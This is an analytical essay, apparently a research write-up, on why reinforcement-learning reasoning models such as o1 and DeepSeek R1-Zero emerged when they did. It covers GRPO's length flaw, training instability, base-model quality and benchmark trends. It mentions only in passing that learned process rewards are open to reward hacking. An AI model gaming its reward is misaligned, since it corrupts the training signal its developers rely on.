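DeepSeek tried the other two techniques and abandoned both. A process reward model grades each step of a solution, which should help to locate mistakes. But DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic grading was not accurate enough and human grading was too slow to scale. Like other learned rewards, the model was also open to reward hacking. DeepSeek still found such models useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but during large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

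The tree search followed the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by learning from its own searches. DeepSeek had the model break its answers into parts and explored different continuations of each part, using a value model to estimate which were promising. It then trained both models on the solutions it found and repeated the process. The search had far more options to consider than in a board game, because a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations, but then the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model, which had to guide every step, also proved hard to train well enough.

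R1's success shows that neither technique was necessary, but not that either had prevented success before. DeepSeek cautions that its failures with them do not mean they cannot produce good reasoning models. It tried them early in the project, when it was also getting poor results from reinforcement learning on its small models, so a weak base model may have contributed. Avoiding both techniques was also not enough for STaR, which used neither in 2022 and achieved only modest gains.

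These techniques may have caused a different kind of delay by shaping what researchers expected to work. A laboratory that believed reasoning required a good step grader or a search procedure would have spent its time building one, and might never have given the plain method a long run. This kind of delay is hard to measure from published work.

### A flaw in GRPO that lengthens wrong answers

The original GRPO formula has a flaw that complicates the evidence on longer answers: it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token in the longer answer gets only a tenth of the penalty. Each token in a short correct answer likewise gets a larger boost than each token in a long one, so training favors shorter answers when the model is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

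Liu and colleagues pointed this out and proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems.

In a comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer under both versions as the reward improved, but with the original formula they kept growing after that improvement had slowed. The correction stopped this and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. In a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, accuracy and answer length rose together under the original formula. This could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but the correction removed much of the growth in length.

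Some of the increase in answer length during R1-Zero's training may therefore be an artifact of this flaw. It is unclear how much, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not show the division by length. The flaw cannot explain R1-Zero's higher accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source versions of PPO they checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, and it predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text block has the same length. Open-Reasoner-Zero matched DeepSeek's result despite the flaw, so success did not depend on getting every detail of the algorithm right. Details can still affect the final score, as in *VAPO*, where going back to averaging within each answer lowered it from 60% to 53%.

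### Keeping long runs stable

A more modest version of the explanation is that the algorithms were good enough, but developers lacked the software and settings to run them for long. Lambert puts stability first among the reasons reinforcement learning works now, but still calls stability a major research problem.

Developers use two programs in the training loop, and the mismatch between them is one source of trouble. A fast one, such as vLLM, generates the answers, and another computes the updates. Both load the same model, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The algorithm therefore learns from answers sampled with slightly different probabilities from the ones it uses to compute the updates.

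Long answers make this worse. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.1% too high, a 500-token answer would look 1.6 times as likely as it really was, and an 8,000-token answer would look about 3,000 times as likely. Real errors partly cancel out, so the actual distortion is usually much smaller.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether these small differences can ruin a training run on their own. The researchers built a rollout program whose probabilities exactly matched the training program's, then compared it with vLLM. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE because PPO's safeguards could have hidden the effect.

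With vLLM, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its AIME 2024 score fell from 29% to 7%. With the matching program, the score reached 53% and was still improving. The runs were otherwise identical, so the mismatch caused the collapse. In a test with GRPO on a smaller model, clipping did not prevent the problem.

Researchers disagree about the best remedy. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the number format. Most developers now use BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In the older FP16 format it is about 1.001, so rounding errors are roughly eight times smaller. Switching to FP16 made training more stable with several algorithms and model families. A finished model scored about the same on AIME 2024 in both formats (29.9% in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16), so the benefit comes from better learning.

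Another common remedy is to reweight each update by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. According to Qi and colleagues, doing this token by token extends a training run but may not keep it from failing. Using one ratio for the whole answer is more stable but slows learning, because the ratios vary so much. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the token-by-token method corrects the probability of the next token but not the probability of having written the text before it.

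In mixture-of-experts models, the two programs may also send a token through different parts of the network. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a fix that records the route chosen for each token during writing and reuses it during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is a fixed numerical error, and finds that it grows with noise in the training. It proposes adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which it treats as an early warning of collapse. If such different remedies all help, no single one was indispensable.

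The clipping limit also needs careful adjustment. DeepSeek reports that a tight limit blocks learning from many tokens, while a loose one can make training unstable. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the limit so high that a token's probability could rise from 1% to 11% in one update, compared with 1.2% under the common limit of 20%. A high limit may matter for words such as "Wait", which R1-Zero rarely used at first. In *VAPO*, raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% improved the score by 14 points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero kept the 20% limit without trouble, probably because it made only one update per batch of answers, so the limit hardly ever applied.

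The mismatch does not explain the timing well. Public work on it dates mostly from 2025, after o1 and R1 were released. DeepSeek also used separate programs to write answers and to train the model, yet R1-Zero was still improving after 10,400 steps. DeepSeek may have had unpublished fixes, since it credits one of its researchers with work on the stability of mixture-of-experts training. But FP16 was in use before BF16 became standard, and a team in 2022 could have avoided the mismatch by writing the answers with the training program. That would have been slow, but the mismatch is partly a side effect of the faster software that made long rollouts practical.

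This kind of instability also tends to interrupt progress rather than hide it. The run with vLLM improved for 280 steps before it deteriorated, so a researcher would have had reason to look for the fault. PPO's usual settings are a more plausible cause of delay, because in the ByteDance runs the answers shrank and the scores fell from the start. A laboratory that tried long reasoning with those settings in 2023 could easily have concluded that the idea itself did not work.

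## New methods on old models, and old methods on new ones

R1-Zero had all five ingredients at once, so its success cannot show which one earlier attempts lacked. Swapping one ingredient at a time can show this. A useful first split is between the base model and the method, which here means everything else. Pairing an old model with a new method, or a new model with an old method, shows which of the two was missing.

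| What researchers lacked | New method on an old model | Old method on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Only a better base model | fails | works |
| Only a better method | works | fails |
| Both, each useless alone | fails | fails |
| Either one would have been enough | works | works |

Three studies supply most of the evidence. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023 with the algorithms of the time. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a small-scale version of R1-Zero's training method to ten base models. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran older and newer algorithms on the same recent models. The table gives scores before and after training.

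| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Llama 2 7B: 5% → 32% on GSM8K | Mistral 7B: 21% → 75% on GSM8K, 4% → 16% on MATH-500, 0% → 0.2% on AIME 2024 |
| Newer model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 41% → 77% on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 41% → 81% on MATH-500; R1-Zero: 16% → 78% on AIME 2024 |

Only the Qwen scores in the bottom row come from a controlled comparison. In the top row, both the model and the method change, because nobody appears to have published a run of GRPO on Llama 2. Nobody seems to have tried an old method on a new model with answers as long as R1-Zero's, either. Still, the results look most like the first line of the earlier table. A new model did well with the old method, while an old model trained with the new method learned school mathematics but not competition mathematics.

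### Llama 2 with the methods of its time

Havrilla and colleagues rewarded Llama 2 for correct final answers to GSM8K's school word problems. They compared PPO with expert iteration, which works much like STaR. In expert iteration, the model writes 96 answers to each question, and the researchers retrain the original model on the correct ones. Some runs started from a model given only two worked examples in its prompt, and others from a model fine-tuned on worked solutions.

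| Starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, prompt only | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| 13 billion, prompt only | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| 13 billion, fine-tuned | 48% | 53% | 51% |

Reinforcement learning produced large gains when it started from a prompted model, but fine-tuning on worked solutions alone gave better results. A researcher who saw these numbers in early 2024 could reasonably have treated reinforcement learning as a small addition to fine-tuning.

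With 96 attempts per problem, the prompted 13-billion-parameter model solved 27% of the problems before training and 83% after PPO, so a lack of correct answers does not explain the low final scores. A shortage of computing power is not a good explanation either, because the fine-tuned models reached their best PPO scores after about 60,000 rollouts, roughly a ninetieth of R1-Zero's number, and did not improve with more training. The setup may have limited the models. To save memory and keep training stable, the researchers updated only a small set of added weights, and they penalized the model for moving away from its starting point.

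Havrilla and colleagues blamed limited exploration. After reinforcement learning, their fine-tuned models could solve a barely wider range of problems than a model that had received only half the usual fine-tuning. They concluded that progress would depend on new techniques for exploring solutions. Less than a year later, R1-Zero explored far more widely without any such technique, but it had a much stronger base model and wrote much longer answers.

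### One recipe on ten base models

Zeng and colleagues trained their ten models with GRPO, directly from the base models. Each run used just about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. The AIME scores below are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Base model | Released | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 21% → 75% | 4% → 16% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
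| DeepSeekMath 7B | February 2024 | 28% → 79% | 19% → 40% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 40% → 79% | 14% → 23% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 88% → 92% | 65% → 78% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 93% → 96% | 69% → 82% | 4.5% → 27.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | January 2025 | 79% → 92% | 44% → 71% | 0.5% → 13.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B are the same size and started with almost the same AIME score, but only Qwen learned to solve some of the problems. Their scores on easier tests differed greatly from the start, so those scores better predicted what training could achieve. The release date matters less than what the model learned in pretraining, since Llama 3.1 came out only two months before Qwen2.5 and made no progress on AIME.

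Mistral 7B also failed when Zeng and colleagues trained it on the hardest of three problem sets. It rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Many were mixed-language gibberish that ran to the length limit, much like the repetitive output of DeepSeek's small models. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did best when trained on the hardest set.

The study's five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 16% and 80% on MATH-500 after the same kind of training. When Xiong and colleagues trained one model of that size with seven algorithms, its scores ranged only from 76% to 82%. Part of the larger range comes from the harder problems that suited the stronger models, but the base model still seems to matter far more than the algorithm.

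The gains on easy tests are somewhat inflated, because before reinforcement learning a model often fails to give its answer in the expected form. Zeng and colleagues measured 40% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B before this training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured 55% in *OctoThinker* for the same model with eight worked examples in the prompt. Compared with that score, reinforcement learning added about 24 points rather than 40.

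Mistral Small 24B is a partial exception to the idea that training works only if the base model already checks its work and backtracks. These habits appeared in almost none of its answers to olympiad-level problems before training and in about half of them afterwards. A capable model can evidently develop these habits even if they are very rare at first. But having them is not enough, since Llama 3.1 8B checked its work three to four times as often after training and still solved almost no AIME problems.

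The same study tested the usual preparation from before R1, fine-tuning on ordinary worked solutions first. After this step, Mistral Small started higher but ended lower, and it checked and backtracked less. More fine-tuning made the effect worse. With Llama 2, however, the fine-tuned models finished well ahead of the prompted ones. A practice that helped the models of 2023 may therefore have held back their successors, and a laboratory that kept using it would have underestimated how much reinforcement learning could do for newer models.

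### Filtering correct answers on a recent model

Xiong and colleagues tested the filtering idea behind STaR on recent models. Their version, RAFT, samples four answers to each problem and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. An improved version, RAFT++, adds PPO's clipping and a correction for answers generated by a slightly older copy of the model. They scored each method by its average over three mathematics tests.

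| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain filtering achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. Qwen's low starting score and its familiarity with MATH problems inflate its gains, but the difference between algorithms is similarly small on Llama.

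Xiong and colleagues also found that most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE came from ignoring problems the model cannot solve. Plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for wrong answers makes every sampled answer to such a problem less likely, which they found harms the model. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this made little difference.

RAFT differs somewhat from STaR, the 2022 method. STaR generated one answer per question, always choosing the likeliest token, and restarted training from the original model in every round. RAFT samples several varied answers and continues training the current model. Xiong and colleagues also had modern software and a collection of about 860,000 problems. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that researchers were not held back by the lack of a better update rule, but weaker evidence about the rest of the method.

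It also covers only answers of up to 4,096 tokens. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its answers quickly became less varied, and GRPO then overtook it. The difference might have been larger in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

### Changing only the base model's data

If the base model was the missing part, changing its training data should make the same method work. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the training data of Llama-3.2-3B. Under GRPO, the original model learned to write an answer box immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and its GSM8K score fell, while Qwen2.5-3B improved on every test with the same settings.

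The researchers then mid-trained Llama on various kinds of mathematical text before repeating the reinforcement learning. With 20 billion tokens of mid-training in each case, a collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains, while FineMath-4plus led to small ones and to the same repetition. More mathematics was therefore not enough, because the quality of the text mattered. Worked examples with long reasoning helped further but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy. Raising the length limit in steps, from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, kept those runs stable.

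Standard benchmarks of the base model didn't measure the full benefit of mid-training. Versions with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored similarly before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. A laboratory that judged its base models only by these benchmarks could have missed the point at which they became suitable for reinforcement learning.

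The final version, OctoThinker, trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and another 20 billion that included worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen2.5-3B. This is the clearest evidence for the base-model explanation, because the architecture, the algorithm and the reinforcement learning problems stayed the same.

The mid-training would not have been expensive in 2023, since it took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 1.3% of GPT-3's pretraining. But some of the materials did not exist then. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, released in July 2024, select and rewrite much of the web text, and the best version of OctoThinker also learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek's models. That reasoning was helpful but not essential, since a version trained on short solutions did only slightly worse.

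Llama's difficulties may also depend on details of the setup. In the token-borrowing study, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen3 models with the same GRPO recipe, and all three gained about 13 points on MATH-500. But Llama started at 46% in their study and at 7% in OctoThinker, so the two studies probably used different prompts or different versions of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found smaller and less stable gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is more than twice as large.

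The electronics company Xiaomi went further and designed a 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning from the beginning. *MiMo* (2025) describes three stages of pretraining on 25 trillion tokens in total. The company rebuilt its tools for extracting text from web pages because common ones dropped equations and code. It raised mathematics and code to about 70% of the data in the second stage and added solutions written by reasoning models in the third.

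| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.2% | 10.1% |
| MiMo-7B before reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 32.9% |
| MiMo-7B after reinforcement learning | – | 56.4% |

Reinforcement learning directly from MiMo's base model brought it to 56.4%, higher than the 47.0% that DeepSeek reached with a Qwen model more than four times as large. Small size therefore did not necessarily prevent reinforcement learning from working. MiMo's base model was also weaker than Qwen's on school problems but much stronger on AIME, which again shows that one test is not enough to judge a base model.

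*MiMo* is weaker evidence about the timing than *OctoThinker*. Xiaomi trained a new model from scratch, so it differed from Qwen and Llama in more than its data. Xiaomi also relied on solutions from reasoning models, which no other company could have used before OpenAI built the first such model. Much of MiMo's ability probably came from those solutions, since it already solved a third of the exam before reinforcement learning.

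Xiaomi also trained a version that was first fine-tuned on about 500,000 samples, many of them distilled from other models, and it reached 68.2% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning first therefore does not always hurt. The short solutions that limited Mistral Small contained little checking or backtracking for reinforcement learning to build on.

### When each ingredient became available

The swaps suggest which ingredients mattered most, and dates show which of them researchers could have used earlier.

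| Ingredient | Publicly available |
|---|---|
| An algorithm without a critic (REINFORCE) | 1992 |
| Computing power for a run of R1-Zero's size | about 2020 |
| Mathematics problems with answer keys (MATH, GSM8K) | 2021 |
| Retraining on a model's own correct answers (STaR) | 2022 |
| A 32,768-token context window (GPT-4) | March 2023 |
| Fast software for writing many answers (vLLM) | 2023 |
| GRPO | February 2024 |
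| Open base models strong in mathematics (Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5) | August–September 2024 |
| verl, a free program for large reinforcement learning runs | September 2024 |
| Proof that the method works (o1) | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 |
| Long reasoning to copy (R1) | January 2025 |

Strong open base models, verl and the news of o1 reached researchers outside the largest companies at almost the same time, in late summer 2024, so the dates alone don't show which mattered most. Verl made training easier, but other libraries already existed, so it probably mattered least. The base models probably mattered most. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that trying the new recipe on DeepSeekMath in February 2024 would have produced large gains on school problems and almost none on AIME.

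DeepSeek-V3 came last among the ingredients that R1-Zero used. OpenAI's case is different, because it had a strong model much earlier.

### The eighteen months after GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 (R&D World) and released o1 on September 12, 2024 (Metz, 2024). If a good base model was all that OpenAI needed to build o1, it is unclear why it took another 18 months.

GPT-4 was probably good enough for reinforcement learning to make at least some progress on reasoning. Havrilla and colleagues list it at 91% on GSM8K, about the same as the Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before reinforcement learning. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the training raised those models' AIME scores by between 11 and 23 points. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 had already gone through post-training, and *MiMo* shows that models with similar GSM8K scores can differ greatly on harder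 problems. OpenAI seems to have built o1 on GPT-4o, which it released only four months before o1, so some of the delay may have come from waiting for a better or cheaper base model.

Development time explains a large part of the gap. The technology site Gizbot dates OpenAI's breakthrough in combining language models, reinforcement learning and longer thinking to 2023. If so, at least eight of the 18 months passed between the first success and any public sign of it. But the date is second-hand, and an early result on mathematics problems may have been far from a model that OpenAI could release.

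OpenAI's researchers also describe slow progress before that point. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that Hunter Lightman joined in 2022 and, while colleagues launched ChatGPT, worked on a team called MathGen that taught models to solve high-school competition problems. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview after o1's release, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that the model had taken years of research, much of which had not worked. Lightman recalled that the team had built several specialized math systems before one general method, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", beat them all.

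Those fixes may have included something still missing in March 2023, but OpenAI has not said what they were. Lightman also said that many of the company's problems are engineering problems, because running new algorithms on new systems at large scale is difficult. His remark fits the evidence that small faults can ruin long training runs, and it suggests that the delay came from having to make many repairs. Experiments with finished software cannot reproduce such a delay.

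Lack of attention from researchers was probably another cause. Brown said that many became disillusioned with reinforcement learning after GPT-3, when language models succeeded without much of it. OpenAI's leaders kept funding the work despite early setbacks. But even there, the idea of letting the model think for longer came up as a baseline, while the team was discussing how to make models backtrack. Brown said that backtracking and self-correction then appeared almost on their own. According to Lightman, Brown suggested longer thinking several times during the project, and it helped each time.

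These recollections show that a well-funded team with a strong base model spent time on more complicated ideas first. They come from people whose project succeeded, and they do not show that longer thinking would have worked on an earlier model. Havrilla and colleagues' results would have encouraged other laboratories to try more complicated ideas first too, since plain reinforcement learning soon stopped improving Llama 2.

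Secrecy affected outsiders more than OpenAI. The company hid o1's chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons, and Brown compared this to keeping a leading model's weights private. Yet DeepSeek and Moonshot published R1 and Kimi k1.5 in the same week, four months after o1, so the details OpenAI kept secret cannot have been very hard to rediscover. Knowing that the method worked may have been more useful than those details, because it justified assigning people and processors to long runs.

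It is unlikely that the two companies each overcame a separate obstacle in the same week. The announcement of o1 is a plausible common cause, although both companies were also getting better data and stronger base models at the time, and either may have timed its release to match the other's. The four months after the announcement were enough for several attempts, since R1-Zero's final run took just over eight days. But DeepSeek's smaller models had failed to learn, and it released V3 only in December 2024, so o1's example would probably not have been enough without a stronger base model.

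## How large and how sudden the gain was

o1 looked sudden to anyone who followed public releases. Whether the gain really was sudden depends on the comparison: with the previous public model, with the same model earlier in its training, or with the long-run trend among leading models.

| Comparison | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two public releases | GPT-4o and o1 on AIME 2024 | from 9.3% to 74.4% in one announcement |
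| One training run | R1-Zero on AIME 2024 | from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps |
| Long-run trend | the leading models on a broad index, September 2024 | about nine months ahead of the earlier trend |

### Between two public releases

The jump looks unusually large on AIME, since o1 gained much less on science questions and human raters saw no gain on some writing tasks. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

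In index figures that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the highest score rose from 130.0 to 136.6 when OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1-preview, and to 142.7 with the full o1 in December 2024. These were the two largest steps between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026, and no later step exceeded 3.2 points. According to the technology site The Decoder, o1 led the index for just over three months, compared with about a year for GPT-4.

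### How much pretraining would have matched o1

Another way to express the size of the jump is to ask how much more computing power GPT-4o's pretraining would have needed to reach o1's score. Epoch AI calls this the compute-equivalent gain and estimates it as follows:

1. Take several GPT models and fit an S-shaped curve to their benchmark scores as a function of training compute.
2. Find the point where the curve reaches o1's score, and read off the compute.
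3. Divide that by the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{\text{compute at which the curve reaches o1's score}}{\text{GPT-4o's training compute}}$$

On GPQA Diamond, the estimated gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 9. For early reasoning models on the hardest MATH problems and a practice version of AIME, the estimates are around 10. o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. If compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, a ninefold increase takes about 19 months.

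Epoch AI repeated the calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training. Estimates of the gain ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central value of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without an extended chain of thought, so the gain can be roughly split between training and longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, a factor of about 3 each ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). The split is imprecise because even without extended thinking the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

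The figure of 9 is also very sensitive to the curve's slope and is best read as an order of magnitude. If GPT-4o lies on the curve, a slope 20% less steep would give about 16, and one 20% steeper would give about 6. The curve is probably too steep, because newer GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, and the method attributes the effects of both to compute. That would make the true gain larger than 9. The figure could also be too high, because if GPT-4o already scored above the curve for its compute, the method counts that advantage as part of o1's gain. Epoch AI also had few models to work with, could not rule out contaminated test data, and had to assume that GPT-4o was o1's starting point.

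The gain varied between benchmarks. Among those for which Epoch AI had scores for both kinds of model, about 10% showed practically no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. But benchmarks tend to have definite answers that are easy to check, and this training works best on such problems, so the average gain across benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

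### Within one training run

R1-Zero's accuracy climbed gradually, by about 6 points per thousand steps on average, and the one visible jump came when DeepSeek raised the length limit. Daily tests during the eight-day run would have shown gains of 7 or 8 points at a time.

The public saw only the start and end of this process. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, and they score 133.1 and 139.7 on Epoch AI's index. That gain of 6.6 points came in 25 days, whereas leading models had previously taken about a year to improve that much. The gain understates the effect of reasoning training, because the released V3 had already learned from an early version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on an older model.

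The gradual curve partly reflects how DeepSeek measured progress. Pass@1 is an average over problems and attempts, so it can rise smoothly even if the model learns each problem abruptly. Other measures can make a smooth improvement look like a jump. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports the accuracy of the most common answer among 16 attempts, which ended at 86.7%. Suppose a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer to a problem, and training raises its pass@1 on that problem from 40% to 60%. The chance that right answers form a majority of the 16 then rises from 14% to 72%.

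### Noise in small replications

Many of the gains reported after R1 were much smaller than R1-Zero's, and some were small enough to be due to chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of pass@1 across runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small tests. The two AIME exams from 2024 have 30 problems in total, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

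The size of this variation is not surprising. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 8.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Averaging 64 runs, as DeepSeek did, reduces this to about one point. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. But averaging does not remove every source of error. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8.

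The researchers retested published models under the same conditions and found that reinforcement learning on small distilled versions of R1 had produced little or no statistically significant gain. Reinforcement learning on base models such as Qwen2.5-Math did help, but the resulting models often did worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Models trained by reinforcement learning also did much worse on AIME 2025 than on the older exam, a sign of overfitting. Open-Reasoner-Zero was a consistent exception.

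These findings cast doubt on many claims that one small change to the method added a few points, but they are weak evidence against the main gain, because distilled models already have most of the improvement at the start.

### Whether the trend changed in 2024

A large step between releases can still fit a long-run trend if slow periods surround it. To test this, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to record-setting models without reasoning training and another to record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The reasoning line begins in September 2024 at 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate.

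The first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, both scored below the top of the old trend's 90% prediction range for a new record in mid-September 2024, which was about 137.8. The full o1 clearly broke from the trend in December, when it scored 142.7 and the range extended only to 139.2. Epoch AI drew that range using models up to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had less data. The scores predate a November 2026 change to the index's statistical model, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

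Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, each time using only earlier data and testing the predictions against the next six months. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. These lines showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. This supports the idea of a break, but several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not firmly establish the shape of the change.

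An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, but its method may explain the early date. A line that can bend but not jump has to start rising before a jump to fit the points after it. The two lines from September 2026, extended backwards, meet in February 2024, when no reasoning model was public. The early date is therefore compatible with a jump in September 2024. In the same analysis, Epoch AI put the pace at about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after, and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

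METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly software work, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) compared how quickly the horizon had doubled on its original tasks and on an enlarged set.

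| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Later starting points give faster growth on both sets, which suggests that growth accelerated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is no faster than METR had already estimated for the period since 2024. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a horizon of up to 27 hours.

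Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range during the period in question, going from a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

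Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is more reassuring about the doubling time, but it does not answer Fithian's objection, which would apply even if every human time were exact.

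*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends the objection to every measure of AI capability. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI capability has equal units, so whether progress sped up can depend on the choice of scale. This is a good reason not to take a figure such as "twice as fast" literally. It matters less for the finding that o1 did much better than its predecessor on the same exam.

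### How much of it was reasoning training

The evidence that reasoning training caused the gain is strongest for the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, because OpenAI seems to have used the same base model for both. The evidence is weaker for the trend, because several things changed within a few months. Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, models began to write long chains of thought, and companies used more compute on each answer.

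Models without reasoning training also improved faster from mid-2024. Their highest score on the index rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5. Some of the later models may have learned from text written by reasoning models, as V3 did. But an improved Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.7, came out only 12 days after o1-preview, too soon to have learned much from it, so better pretraining or other post-training was probably also raising scores. The contrast depends on only a few models, and GPT-4's unusually high score for its date makes earlier progress look slower.

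The pattern across tasks points to reinforcement learning. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on this setting in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. More recent tests fit this pattern. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

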